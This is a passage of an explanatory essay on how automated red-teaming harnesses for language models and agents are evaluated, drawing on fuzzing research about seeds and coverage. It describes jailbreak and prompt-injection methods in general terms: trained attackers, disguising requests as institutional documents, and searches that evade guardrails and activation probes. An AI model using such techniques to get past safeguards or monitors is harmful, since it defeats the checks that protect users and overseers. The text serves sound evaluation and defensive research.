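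Some researchers use even smaller attackers. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection with an attacker of 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each target, including the defended versions. Each attacker then made 864 attempts, eight for each of 108 unseen examples. They ran another 800 attempts on the 100 examples used to train the attacker, which they consider the harder test of the defence.

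Training a new attacker for each defended version matters for the comparison because an attacker trained only on the undefended model might fail after a superficial change to the target. That failure would make the defence look more effective than it is.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) compares a trained attacker with ready-made templates. On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the agent's model, the best template had an ASR of 8.01% and the trained attacker 39.62%. The agent completed 64.8% of its users' own tasks under the trained attack, compared with 33.9% under the template, so users would have had less reason to suspect that anything was wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, and the difference may be larger or smaller on current ones.

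Capability still matters at the start of training, because the attacker needs some early successes to learn from. Yin and colleagues point out that earlier attackers trained by reinforcement learning had no such successes against frontier models. If a developer trains a small attacker directly against a strong agent, sees no attack succeed and reports that the agent is robust, the attacker may have failed only because it had no early successes to learn from.

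A trained attacker's skills may also be narrow. In OpenAI's experiments, attackers that trained against one fixed defender improved mainly against that defender and did worse on others. They also tended to settle on one style of attack. Training against several defenders at once produced more varied attacks, and many of those worked only on the model the attacker had devised them for.

Whether the attacker or the target was trained last may matter more than which of them is larger. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's ASR against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in a set of prompt injection scenarios. Yin and colleagues' attacker, a far smaller model than GPT-Red, broke Luna in 93.8% of cases. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, whereas Yin and colleagues trained their attacker on Luna and Terra after OpenAI had finished them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because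 the scenarios differed and Yin and colleagues counted a case as broken if any of ten attempts worked.

### How much scaffolding helps a weak attacker

Scaffolding is everything in the harness around the attacker model, such as its memory, its instructions and the steps it must follow. Chen and colleagues built a harness called GALA that records which tactics worked and revises its prompts after a failed conversation. They compared it with GOAT, an earlier harness whose attacker model chooses from a fixed list of tactics. Each harness could hold a conversation of up to five turns and make one more attempt if the first failed. The goals were 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, and the target was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

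| Attacker model | ASR with GOAT | ASR with GALA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 87% |

GALA's better scaffolding raised the ASR of GPT-3.5, the weaker attacker, by 17 percentage points over the older GOAT harness. Replacing GPT-3.5 with Qwen raised ASR by 46 points in GOAT and 36 in GALA. Scaffolding therefore made up some of the difference between the models, but GPT-3.5 in GALA still did much worse than Qwen in GOAT. Qwen's ASR was 7 points higher in GALA than in GOAT, but with only 100 goals, that difference could easily be due to chance.

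Chen and colleagues also looked at why GPT-3.5 did worse. It rated its progress too low and sometimes recorded a partial answer from the target as a refusal, so it misread the feedback the scaffolding was meant to use. It was also worse at turning a sensible plan into a prompt. Its prompts were often too direct and detailed, which made the harmful intent easy for the target to detect. A weak attacker model can therefore cause errors at several steps of the loop, and more attempts will help little if it misjudges their results.

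Feedback from the target helps an attacker that can use it. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker a tool for sending drafts to the target and seeing the results before it submitted a final attack. With the same number of queries, this attacker had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than one with the same weights that made independent attempts, and its lead grew as the number of queries increased.

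A shared memory can help too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that an attacker running on Gemini Flash 3.8 benefited from a database of strategies that the harness updated during the test, so it could use lessons from earlier cases in later ones. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) examines reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as attackers that can run a jailbreak on their own. Such models may do some of the planning that older attackers needed scaffolding for.

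### Does the rule hold for agents?

The evidence on agents is more limited, but attacker strength seems to matter there too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* tested several attacker models on a range of agents and found that the agents resisted fewer attacks as the attacker became stronger. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust target. When Argon attacked Argon, 34% of attacks succeeded with the largest query limit and 13% with a limit of 150 queries.

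The 34% is close to the 31% that the jailbreak curve predicts for an attacker and target of equal ability. This is probably a coincidence, since the figure depends heavily on the budget and the jailbreak study allowed only 25 attempts per goal. Still, the result shows that the most robust model in the test was far from safe against an attacker of its own ability.

In the same paper, the harness used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini Flash 3.6, including the defences that Google runs outside the model. It found a successful injection in 6 of 80 cases within 25 queries, an ASR of 7.5%. This result is harder to interpret because the low rate might be due to Google's outside defences, the model's training, the small query budget or the limits of GLM-5.3, and we can't tell which from the ASR alone.

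The target half of the rule needs more care with agents, because an agent has to carry out the injected task, and a very weak one may be unable to. A chat model can break its rules just by writing something. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) tested agents built on Qwen models of different sizes. The agents' success at ordinary tasks and their vulnerability both rose sharply from the smallest models to the mid-sized ones, though risk did not keep rising steadily with size. The paper warns against reading the low risk of the smallest agents as safety. An office agent that can't reliably use its calendar will often fail to add the user's dentist appointment as well as the stranger's duck reminder.

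If an agent isn't capable enough to carry out some attacks, a better model could raise the attack success rate even if it is better at recognising attacks, because it can now complete the ones it fails to recognise. Developers can check for this by measuring how often the agent completes comparable harmless tasks.

### Weaker than which component?

A guardrail is usually a separate model from the attacker and the agent, and often a far smaller one. An attacker that is weaker than the agent may be much stronger than the guardrail protecting the agent, so a test description that calls the attacker "weak" is incomplete unless it identifies the model the attacker is weaker than.

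*AgentRedBench* (2026) shows how little some small guardrails contribute. It tests agents connected to 24 business services in 215 scenarios. Without a guardrail, the ASR ranged from 32% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% on Gemini 3 Flash. Three open guardrails, Llama Guard 3, PromptGuard 2 and WildGuard, each detected at most 1.5% of the attacks. If successful attacks were as easy to detect as the rest, adding one of these guardrails to the Claude agent would lower its ASR from 32% to about 31.5% at best, so almost all the resistance in that test would come from Claude.

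Small guardrails can still work. The same researchers trained a small classifier on attack records from the benchmark, and it reduced the ASR by 75 to 77 percentage points on agents from three model families. It takes about 39 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor and raised no false alarms on the real harmless data in the test. The classifier must be far less capable generally than the attacker model, but it blocked almost all the attacks because it had learned surface features that they tend to share. The gain carried over to attackers whose records the researchers had left out of training, though an attacker that deliberately avoids those features would be a harder test.

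The capability gap has no clear meaning for a guardrail like this, because a classifier can't be tested on MMLU-Pro. An activation probe is a more extreme case, since it is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) used several language models to attack a probe meant to flag high-stakes situations from Llama-3.3-70B's activations. Every attacker was far more capable than the probe, so a rule based only on capability would predict that all of them would succeed easily.

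Only GPT-5 came close to that. About half of the texts it wrote to evade the probe succeeded. When the task was to trigger false alarms, its success rate rose from 20% before any feedback to 88% in the second half of its attempts. The best open model reached 17.5%. Among the remaining attackers, success had no obvious relation to size, and GPT-OSS-120B, one of the larger ones, seemed to do worst. Several attackers had no success until they received feedback. Against this guardrail, learning from the probe's past mistakes mattered more than outscoring it on a general benchmark.

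A developer can still test a guardrail with an attacker that is weaker than the agent's model. If the model refuses nearly everything the attacker writes, the harness can attack the guardrail alone and use the guardrail's verdicts as feedback. The attacker then doesn't have to persuade the stronger model, and the developer can learn something about the guardrail from the number of attacks that pass. The judge must still check that each attack contains a real harmful request, because a guardrail should let harmless text through.

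Multiplying that pass rate by the agent's compliance rate from a separate test would give only a rough estimate of the combined risk. The attacks that pass a guardrail most easily may be so mild or obscure that the agent does not act on them. Other attacks may pass the guardrail and still work because the agent understands a rare language or an encoding that its smaller guardrail does not. A weak attacker model may be unable to write fluently in that language or encoding, in which case the harness would miss this weakness however often it ran. To find it, the attacker has to be as good as the agent at that language or encoding, though it can be weaker overall.

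## Seeds: how the starting prompts shape what is found

Two harnesses with the same attacker model can find very different weaknesses if they start from different seeds. Fuzzing researchers have measured how large this effect can be by rerunning a fuzzer on the same program and changing only the starting file.

### Seed experiments in fuzzing

Klees and colleagues compared the fuzzer AFL with AFLFast, a later variant meant to improve on it. They started both from an empty file and then from one small valid file. For nm, which lists the names inside a compiled program, the valid file was a compiled "hello world" program. For FFmpeg, which processes video, it was a short generated clip. The table gives the median number of crashing inputs after 24 hours.

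| Program | Fuzzer | Empty seed | One valid seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nm | AFL | 448 | 23 |
| nm | AFLFast | 1,239 | 24 |
| cxxfilt | AFL | 540.5 | 572.5 |
| cxxfilt | AFLFast | 1,400 | 1,364 |
| FFmpeg | AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
| FFmpeg | AFLFast | 369.5 | 129 |
| FFmpeg | AFL without coverage feedback | 0 | 5,000 |

On nm, AFLFast looks nearly three times as good as AFL when tested only with the empty seed, but the two are indistinguishable with the valid seed. On cxxfilt the seed hardly mattered, perhaps because the "valid" file was only 16 random characters. The largest reversal was on FFmpeg, where AFL with its coverage feedback switched off found no crashes from an empty file but far more than standard AFL or AFLFast from a valid clip. Results also varied between valid clips, with around 100 crashes from one and fewer than five from another.

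The origin of the seeds can also favour one fuzzer over another. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) ranked four fuzzers by how much of one program's code they reached. When the seeds came from earlier runs of the fuzzer LibFuzzer, LibFuzzer finished last, and a random run of another fuzzer, AFL, had an 85% chance of beating a random LibFuzzer run. When the seeds came from AFL, AFL finished last and that chance fell below 1%. This is probably because a fuzzer's old output already covers what that fuzzer is good at reaching, which leaves it less to add. Across 11 programs, seed properties had fairly small effects on average, but large differences between seed sets were still enough to change the ranking.

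*Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues, 2021) compared six ways of choosing seeds. Minimised sets gave the best results, ahead of a single file, an empty file and a collection of thousands. A minimised set is the smallest set of files that exercises the same parts of the program as a full collection. A very large collection contains many files with the same effect, and the fuzzer wastes time mutating all of them. But *Corpus Distillation for Effective Fuzzing* (2019) points out that too little variety leaves whole areas of behaviour unexplored.

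The good results from empty seeds on nm and FFmpeg do not necessarily contradict this. Klees and colleagues compared the empty file with at most nine valid ones, on a handful of programs, and never with a large minimised set. Both groups recommend testing with more than one seed and reporting exactly which seeds were used.

Many researchers have ignored that advice. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023. Half of them did not disclose their seeds, and 37 did not even mention what type of seed they used. Eight gave different seeds to the fuzzers they were comparing, although three of those had a technical reason.

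### What counts as a seed in an attack harness

An attack harness starts its search from a list of goals, the instructions and examples in the attacker model's prompt, what that model learned in training, and usually some attack templates. Each of these narrows the search differently.

The goals determine which weaknesses the harness can find. If every goal for the office agent is about adding calendar entries, the harness could run for weeks without testing whether a stranger's email can make the agent forward the user's mail.

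Templates limit the style of attack. An attacker model that rewrites a role-play story will usually produce another role-play story. A harness such as GPTFuzzer, which adds a new template to its pool only if the template succeeds, narrows the search further. If the first few variants of one kind of attack all fail, that kind adds no new templates to the pool, even if the twentieth variant would have worked.

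The attacker model's instructions can matter more than the templates. In one experiment by Gautam and colleagues, a coding agent added seven new attack techniques to a harness and rewrote the general instructions to include advice about the specific targets. The new instructions produced the largest single improvement. Examples in the prompt have a similar influence, since language models tend to imitate them.

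An attacker model that receives only a goal still starts with more than an ordinary fuzzer given an empty file, because its training data probably included hundreds of pages about jailbreaks. Without specific guidance, the evolutionary search used by Nasr and colleagues tried encodings, foreign languages, unusual data formats and disguises such as fake system logs. "At a glance", they noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature and the internet.

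That informal impression doesn't prove that attacker models can't invent anything. The median successful search needed only 13 to 110 of the 800 queries allowed, depending on the model and the defence, and when a known strategy works that quickly, nothing pushes the search towards a new one. Still, this reliance on known strategies means that a guardrail could block every strategy in the literature, and so defeat a harness like this one, while remaining open to an unpublished strategy.

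An older attacker model's training data also lacks any jailbreaks published after it was collected. Developers who use a cheap, older attacker therefore have more need to supply recent templates themselves.

### Goals that break no rule

A flawed list of goals can spoil a test even if the rest of the harness works well. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts that Junjie Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods. There were ten prompts for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, which Chu and colleagues had based on the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

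The models often complied without any attack, which was the first sign of a problem. With the bare prompts and one reply to each, the ASR was already 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study, and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories it was between 80% and 94%. These rates mean that either the models were extremely unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless.

Chouldechova and colleagues found many prompts that a model could answer without breaking the policies under any reasonable reading. The adult-content category, for instance, included questions about how to use dating apps successfully and how adult websites charge for subscriptions.

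They individually classified only the ten prompts about political activities, one of which was a clear violation. According to their notes, many of the others were borderline because most of the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as write campaign material, without giving the details it would need. A model that replies "yes, tell me about your campaign" has not yet written any campaign material. In the sample replies, Llama 3 refused the one clear violation and answered the vaguer requests.

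Harmless goals raise the ASR and can also make a bad guardrail look as good as a perfect one. Suppose that 30 of 100 goals are harmless and the judge counts any helpful reply as a success. Without a guardrail, the agent answers all 30 harmless requests and 28 of the 70 harmful ones, so the ASR is 58%. A perfect guardrail blocks all the harmful requests and no others, which lowers the ASR to 30%. A guardrail that blocks half of all requests at random leaves 15 harmless and 14 harmful successes, for an ASR of 29%. A developer comparing the two by ASR would have a slight reason to prefer the random guardrail.

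A developer can catch most of this with little effort by comparing the goals to the written policy before the test and running each goal once with no attack. If the unprotected agent complies with a goal stated in plain words, a person should check whether the goal is harmful at all.

### Guardrails trained on the test attacks

Public attacks are convenient both as seeds for a harness and as training data for a guardrail. When the harness starts from attacks the guardrail was trained on, the test partly measures the guardrail's memorization of its training data.

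Suppose a guardrail blocks 99% of attacks from families it saw in training and 40% of attacks from other families. If 90% of the test attacks come from familiar families, the guardrail blocks 93% of them overall. If only half do, it blocks about 70%. In either case, an attack from an unfamiliar family gets through 60% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues describe PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector as small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known jailbreaks or injections. On AgentDojo's standard attack template, PIGuard lowered the attack success rate against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 0%, but a search that could rewrite its attacks succeeded in 71% of cases.

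While reaching 0%, PIGuard also cut the share of users' ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, so it was blocking a lot of harmless text as well. Training on known attacks does not guarantee a good score on a known template. PromptGuard lowered the ASR in the same test only from 30% to 26%. These results don't show how much of PIGuard's success came from overlap with its training data, because Nasr and colleagues did not measure the overlap.

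A public template can also be too old to test a defence. The same AgentDojo template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, although the search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. A developer who used only the template would have recorded a 0% attack success rate for all seven defences that Nasr and colleagues added to GPT-5 Mini, and could have wrongly credited any of them with stopping the attacks.

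Nasr and colleagues argue that such overlap is worse in security than elsewhere in machine learning. A spam filter overfitted to known spam is still useful, because much of the new spam will look similar. But an attacker who knows that a guardrail blocks the known attacks will try a different one.

### Are good seeds a form of cheating?

A tester could reply that seeds are supposed to bias the search, because they show what works, and real attackers know this too. Someone who wants to break the office agent will start with templates from a forum, so a harness without those templates would be weaker than the attackers it simulates.

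Fuzzing practice supports this. Isosceles' *How to Build a Fuzzing Corpus* explains that good seeds start a fuzzer close to the interesting parts of a program and get it past obstacles it might never overcome alone. Building a good collection by hand takes a long time, so *SeedAIchemy* (2025) presents a tool that uses language models to help gather seed files from open-source projects and the web.

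On FFmpeg, AFL without coverage feedback depended entirely on good starting inputs. This suggests that a weak attacker model that meets only refusals may also need good templates to find anything.

So the reply is right about finding weaknesses. If a template from a forum breaks the agent, the agent has a weakness, even if the attacker model did not think of the attack itself. But the templates are attacks that worked on earlier models, and the developers of the agent and its guardrail have had time to train on them. If the templates fail, that is good evidence only that the agent resists people who copy old attacks.

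### Testing with several sets of seeds

The simplest remedy is to run the same harness from different seeds and report each result separately. One run should use a nearly empty seed, such as the goal and a description of the agent's tools, with no templates or examples. Klees and colleagues recommend the empty file for fuzzers as the most general choice, since any program that reads files can start from it. Schloegel and colleagues cite similar advice from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, where runs without seeds show which obstacles a fuzzer can overcome by itself.

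If a harness reaches an ASR of 30% with public templates and 4% without them, the templates account for most of the successes and the attacker model contributes little of its own. A guardrail that learnt to recognise those templates could bring the ASR close to 4% without becoming any better at stopping new attacks.

FuzzBench's developers also advise against starting from a saturated collection, one built up over years of fuzzing, because fuzzers can barely add to it. A developer can create a similar problem by fixing the agent against every attack from one run and then using only those attacks as seeds for the next. Nearly all of them will fail, and the harness will start in the area where the agent has just had the most repairs. Old attacks are still useful in a separate test of whether the repairs hold.

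The fuzzing practice of minimising seed sets is harder to apply to agents, because code coverage is little help with them. A developer could instead keep one seed for each distinct sequence of tool calls, the signal Zhang and colleagues used to guide their harness. Fifty rewordings of one template would then shrink to a few seeds.

To deal with overlap, a developer can keep whole families of attack out of the guardrail's training data and use them only for testing. For example, the guardrail might train on role play and fake system messages but never on encodings. Splitting the prompts at random doesn't work nearly as well, because rewordings of the same template end up in both the training and test sets. Repeating this with a different family left out each time shows how far the guardrail's training carries over to families it wasn't trained on.

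A test needs enough unfamiliar attacks to measure how often they succeed. In the example with 90% overlap, a test of 200 attacks would include only 20 unfamiliar ones. If 12 of those succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, even if the attacks were independent.

Leaving out an attacker model is a weaker precaution than leaving out a family. The small classifier trained on AgentRedBench's records also worked on attackers it had not trained on, but two attacker models trained on the same jailbreak papers may produce similar attacks. A developer who buys a guardrail usually can't control its training data. In that case, attacks that appeared after the guardrail's release are the safest choice.

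Overlap can also distort how strong an attack appears. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish an ASR measured on the goals used to develop an attack from one measured on new goals. If a harness tries 100 templates on 50 goals and reports the best template's score on those 50, part of that score is luck. Running the chosen template on another 50 goals gives a fairer figure.

Disclosing seeds is harder when testing guardrails than when fuzzing software such as FFmpeg, because the next guardrail can be trained on the published attacks. A developer can still report the number, type and source of the seeds, publish some of them and keep the rest private for later tests.

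### Harnesses that rewrite their own strategy

Some recent harnesses are designed to depend less on their seeds by changing the strategy as well as the wording of each prompt. Chen and colleagues' GALA does this by recording which tactics worked. AutoRISE, from Gautam and colleagues, goes further by letting its coding agent rewrite the entire attack program.

To find out how much this freedom matters, Gautam and colleagues ran three versions of AutoRISE against GPT-4.1. All began with the same nine techniques, including role play, hypothetical questions, encodings and gradual escalation. Each had 30 cycles in which the agent edited the program and saw the new score. Success made up 60% of the score, and variety and breadth made up the rest.

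| What the agent could change | Highest ASR | Average ASR, cycles 18–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only, such as how often to use each technique | 55% | 46% |
| Numbers, instructions and new templates | 83% | 64% |
| The whole program | 85% | 79% |

The first version soon settled on the few seed techniques that worked against GPT-4.1 and could not improve further. Its 46% is roughly what the original seeds could achieve with good tuning. A developer who stopped there would have missed many attacks that the same models could produce with fewer constraints.

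The other two versions had almost the same best result, but new templates gave only one or two cycles of fresh attacks before the prompts began to resemble earlier ones, while the unrestricted version kept its ASR high. Its agent wrote eight new prompt generators, which disguised requests as institutional documents such as peer reviews and incident reports, and it learnt to choose different disguises for different kinds of harm.

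Even so, the paper describes these generators, which went well beyond the seeds in form, as combinations of two or more of the original techniques. Because all three versions of the agent started from the same nine techniques, this experiment can't show whether it would have found the same attacks from a different nine, or from none.

Gautam and colleagues also used AutoRISE to produce fixed prompt sets, which they compared with established public ones. On models not used to develop the attacks, the first set's ASR was 17 points higher than the best public set's. A second set, developed against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, gained up to 16 points on well-defended models where the public prompts mostly failed.

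Some of that gain may come from the prompts being new, because developers have had years to train their models on the public sets but no chance to train on these. A fairer comparison would give the older methods the same budget to write fresh prompts. Gautam and colleagues plan to release their prompts, after which developers can train on them too.

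## Coverage: how much of the attack space was tried

A harness that starts from nine techniques may never try a tenth, and readers can't detect the omission from its ASR. Fuzzing researchers address the same problem by measuring coverage, the share of some defined set of behaviours or code that the tests have exercised.

### What code coverage measures

For ordinary software, the simplest set to count is the lines of the program. This one splits a restaurant bill, with 10% off for groups of more than 20:

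```
1  def share(total, people):
2      if people > 20:
3          return 0.9 * totl / people
4      return total / people
```

It has two bugs. Line 3 misspells "total", so the program crashes whenever it gets there. Line 4 divides by zero if the number of people is zero.

A tester who tries a bill of 60 for 3 people runs lines 2 and 4 and gets the right answer. Not counting the heading in line 1, this test covers two of three lines, or 67%. More tests with small groups will never reveal the misspelling in line 3, because none of them runs that line. A test with 30 people reveals it and brings coverage to 100%. The division by zero remains undetected because line 4 has run only with harmless values.

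Running a line is therefore necessary for finding a bug in it, but not sufficient. Many bugs are harder to trigger than this one. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) point out in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* that some appear only after the program has run statements in different places in a particular order.

### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

If a fuzzer finds no bugs, the program may be sound or the fuzzer may be ineffective. Coverage at least distinguishes a fuzzer that ran most of the code from one that ran very little of it, so researchers often use it to compare fuzzers when bugs are rare.

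Böhme and colleagues tested whether coverage indicates how well a fuzzer finds bugs. They ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours, repeated each combination 20 times, and reduced 341,595 bug reports to 235 distinct bugs. Coverage and bugs found rose together during a campaign, with an average correlation of 0.91. But the correlation between the fuzzers' rankings by coverage and by bugs found was only about 0.5.

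Both figures are rank correlations, which are 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of fuzzers and *d* is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. If four fuzzers rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by coverage and 2, 1, 4, 3 by bugs, Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 0.6.

Two invented fuzzers show how a strong correlation can go with poor agreement:

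| Time | A: branches covered | A: bugs found | B: branches covered | B: bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 1 | 900 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 1,100 | 2 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 23 hours | 1,200 | 3 | 1,100 | 4 |

For each fuzzer, the number of bugs found rises in step with coverage, so the correlation over time is 1. But fuzzer A always has more coverage and fuzzer B always has more bugs, so ranking them by coverage reverses their ranking by bugs. Part of the 0.91 correlation is almost guaranteed, because total coverage and total bugs can't fall during a campaign.

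Chance differences between runs don't explain all the disagreement. Even for pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, coverage and bugs usually favoured different fuzzers on 10% to 20% of the programs.

In July 2026, Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, published *In Bugs We Trust?* in reply. They suspected that the ranking by bugs was itself too noisy to serve as a standard. They split the test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They call the average agreement over 10,000 splits the concordance of the measure. For FuzzBench, they reused the earlier data, which covered nine fuzzers and 16 test programs. They also ran eight fuzzers on 18 test programs from Magma, a benchmark whose makers put 138 known bugs back into more recent versions of the software.

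| Measure on one half | Measure on the other half | Agreement, FuzzBench | Agreement, Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the benchmark predicted the ranking of fuzzers by bugs found on the other half better than bugs did. A fuzzer that ranked first by bugs on one half often ranked fourth to sixth on the other. Madadi and colleagues compare coverage to hours of study and bugs to exam marks. When an exam has few questions, marks depend heavily on which topics come up, so hours of study may predict the next mark better.

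Noise could account for most of the disagreement between the measures. By a standard rule of thumb, two noisy measures of the same thing should agree at about the square root of the product of their concordances. The expected values are 0.56 for FuzzBench and 0.69 for Magma, fairly close to the observed 0.63 and 0.61.

A stable ranking can still be irrelevant. For example, ranking the fuzzers alphabetically would give a concordance of 1. Code coverage is useful because researchers have measured its link to bugs, and any substitute for it in red teaming needs the same kind of evidence.

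### Attempted or broken?

Code coverage helps as little with guardrails as it does with agents, because a classifier runs nearly the same code on every text. Researchers have proposed counting several other things, and it matters a great deal whether they count the attacks the harness tried or the ones that succeeded.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* divides threats into six categories and counts a category as covered only if an attack in it scores above a threshold. The paper reports full coverage for its test of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which means the model failed in all six categories. Coverage would have been 0% if the model had resisted every attack or if the harness had crashed before trying one.

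*ASPIRE* (2026), which describes a harness for attacking agents, also counts successes. It compares its harness with three earlier ones, which had attack success rates of at most 0.7% on recent strong models. The paper leaves those three out of its coverage analysis because they had too few successes to analyse, so readers can't tell how much of the attack space those harnesses tried.

Counting broken categories adds information that the ASR doesn't capture. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a comparison from *ASPIRE* between a search that only refined successful attacks and one that only looked for new ones. The refining search had a higher ASR (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81). A developer who wants to repair the agent would prefer the second search's results. If every attack in a campaign fails, though, only a count of attempts can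 show how much the harness tried.

### Grids of attack types

Many harnesses sort attacks into a grid, for example with risk categories as rows and attack styles as columns. Quality-diversity search keeps the best attack found so far in each cell, as the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues did in each of its groups. Coverage is then the share of cells with at least one attack or, more strictly, at least one successful attack.

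In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a grid to measure how many kinds of attack public benchmarks cover. The four rows are the attacker's aims: getting past safety training, hijacking tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. The six columns are the layers of defence that an attack gets around. HarmBench and two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, together covered at most 6 of the 24 cells. None of the three tested disruption, although one published attack of that kind multiplied a model's token use by 46.

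It isn't always clear which cell an attack belongs in. Two people who labelled the same 115 attacks chose the same cell 86.1% of the time, and a second language model matched the original labels for 80.5% of 200 attacks. The paper also credits the agent benchmarks with two cells, but its taxonomy lists no known attacks in one of them. A difference of a few percentage points in coverage may therefore come from the labelling.

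Damianakis and Psounis use a finer classification, PIAtlas, which sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each test scenario, their attacker model writes one injection per sub-technique and then reworks the failures, normally stopping at the first success. On AgentDojo, their harness succeeded with over 90% of the techniques against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, while none of the other harnesses they ran got above 65%.

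At equal cost, the trained attacker from Yin and colleagues had the highest ASR, and a version of AutoPI that only reworked one strong seed came second. The broadest search did not come first, so coverage and ASR can rank harnesses differently, as coverage and bugs found did for fuzzers. The study had only two target models, so it is not yet known whether a harness with broad coverage on one target will find more breaks on another.

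There is better evidence that leaving out a technique can hide a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker, which was free to choose its techniques, in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. That fell to 36% when the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation.

### Distance between attacks

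A tester can measure how different the attacks are from one another instead of drawing a grid. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average distance between the attacks' embeddings measures how diverse the attacks are.

Coverage measures how spread out the attacks are. It isn't a share of all possible attacks, because there is no fixed total. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds instructions for an attacker model by combining harmful requests with tactics from the internet. One request and two tactics already allow more than 8 trillion combinations. A run of 10,000 attempts, the length used in the paper, tries about one in 800 million of them, so the share of possible prompts tried is always practically zero.

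Embeddings also tend to reflect an attack's topic more than its technique. An email about ducks and another about unpaid invoices may have distant embeddings even if both use the same fake system message, and a guardrail that recognises the message will probably block both. Damianakis and Psounis reduce this problem by hiding the attacker's goal before measuring distance, but they warn that superficial edits can inflate distance-based scores.

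None of this work shows that more diverse attacks find more breaks. Zymet and colleagues compared two versions of their method on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The version tuned to explore succeeded in 36.3% of attempts, compared with 56.7% for the version tuned to exploit what had worked. Diversity may still be useful for other purposes, such as training a guardrail on the results.

### Neurons inside the model

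A neural network is made up of many small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number for a given input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test, and argued that it measures the thoroughness of testing much better than code coverage does. On three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

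Neuron coverage soon drew criticism. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons. If coverage that high is so easy to reach, it can't distinguish a careful test from a careless one. The same paper reports that unusual behaviour still turned up after neuron coverage had reached 100%. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title.

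*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) applied coverage criteria to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks and normal requests activated neurons differently enough for a classifier to tell them apart with 93.61% accuracy. This is useful for building a guardrail, but it doesn't show that tests that activate more neurons will find more jailbreaks.

*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, August 2026) uses neurons in another way. It selects a small set whose activity reliably separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and combines that activity into an alarm score between 0 and 1. The harness reads this score before the model writes any reply and favours prompt changes that lower it. The score can therefore guide the search even when the model has refused every attempt so far.

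Prompts with lower alarm scores tend to succeed more often as jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues put 4,000 harmful requests into jailbreak templates, sorted the resulting prompts by alarm score into ten groups, and compared the groups' success rates. On three models, the rank correlation between alarm and success was between −0.93 and −0.98. These correlations are between group averages, so the score is a much rougher guide to any single prompt. Using the score, the harness found a working jailbreak for 96 of 100 harmful questions on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 48 for the best older method.

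However, the score measures how close an attempt came to success, not coverage. A harness could lower the alarm a thousand times with variants of one template. Successful jailbreaks had average scores between 0.49 and 0.63, so some attacks worked while the alarm was still fairly high. A search that only lowers the alarm may miss such attacks. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a developer has only for its own models and open ones.

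### Kinds of user behaviour

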